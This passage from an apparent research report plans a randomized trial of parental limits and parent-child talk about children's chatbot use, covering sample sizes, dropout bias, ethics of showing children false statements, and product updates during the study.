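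For a trial, researchers express the effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. This d has nothing to do with d-prime. A d of 0.3 would lift a child from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. Detecting it takes 2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.3)², or about 175 children per group, and 700 for all four. Less favourable assumptions raise the number:

| Assumption, with a true effect of d = 0.3 | Children per group | All four groups |
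|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 175 | 700 |
| A fifth of usual-practice families already do what the talk group does | About 270 | About 1,090 |
| A stricter standard, because three groups are each compared with usual practice | About 235 | About 930 |
| Half of the variation in test scores is luck | About 350 | About 1,400 |
| A quarter of the children drop out | About 235 to begin with | About 940 |

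Each row changes only one thing, but a real trial would face several at once. A longer test would reduce the problem in the fourth row. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores on a test with 20 answers, it would account for only a third with 40, and the trial would need about 260 children per group instead of 350.

An effect of 0.3 may also be optimistic. The average correlation of −.06 for restriction in the television studies corresponds to a d of about 0.12, and detecting an effect that small would take nearly 1,100 children per group. A programme that families follow every week could have a larger effect than the ordinary differences between households, but nobody yet knows whether it would. A trial with well over a thousand children is still realistic, since Google's trial in Sierra Leone had 1,763.

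A smaller study could drop joint use and assign families to limits, talk, both or neither. Half of the families would have limits and half would talk, so researchers could test both practices with the same 350 children. This design suits how parents behave, because most who set rules also talk. But testing whether combining the two has an extra effect would take about 1,400 children, even if that effect were as large as each separate one.

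*Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* proposes a similar study design for guidance from families and schools, because none of the studies it covers measured both for the same children.

### Ethics, dropout and changing products

The tests require researchers to show children false statements. That seems acceptable if the topics are harmless, the children know that some answers are wrong, and researchers tell them which ones before they leave. Planting a mistake about a medicine's dose would be a bad idea even if they corrected it afterwards.

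Assigning limits at random requires more care. A child who relies on a chatbot for emotional support shouldn't lose it for the sake of a study, so researchers would have to ask about this first and exclude such families. They would also have to exempt schoolwork that requires AI. Children should be able to refuse even if their parents have agreed. If the researchers collect chat logs, they need to tell the child beforehand who will read them and what will happen if they find signs of danger in a chat.

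Some families will also drop out, and they will differ from those who stay. Suppose the limits group begins with 175 children whose average d′ would be 1.0 whatever their parents did. After weeks of arguments, 45 families give up the rules, and their children average 0.6. The remaining 130 children then average about 1.14, even though their judgment hasn't improved. The researchers should therefore also test the children whose families gave up, and count them in their original group. Offering families a small payment for the final test, whether or not they kept to the programme, would probably help more than reminding them again to follow it.

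The product may also change during the trial. ChatGPT's parental alerts changed in both July and August 2026, and a year-long trial would span many such updates. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair because an update reaches all four groups, but the update can still shrink the differences between them. If a company turned on a study mode for every teenager in the third month, the usual-practice families would have a limit too.

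Researchers can't stop AI assistants from being updated during a study, but they can keep the test the same by using printed answers and, for the checking task, a model they run themselves. They could also start families in several waves, so that an update arrives in the first month for some and the fifth for others. If talking helped only the families who finished before a certain update, parents should know that before they copy the programme.
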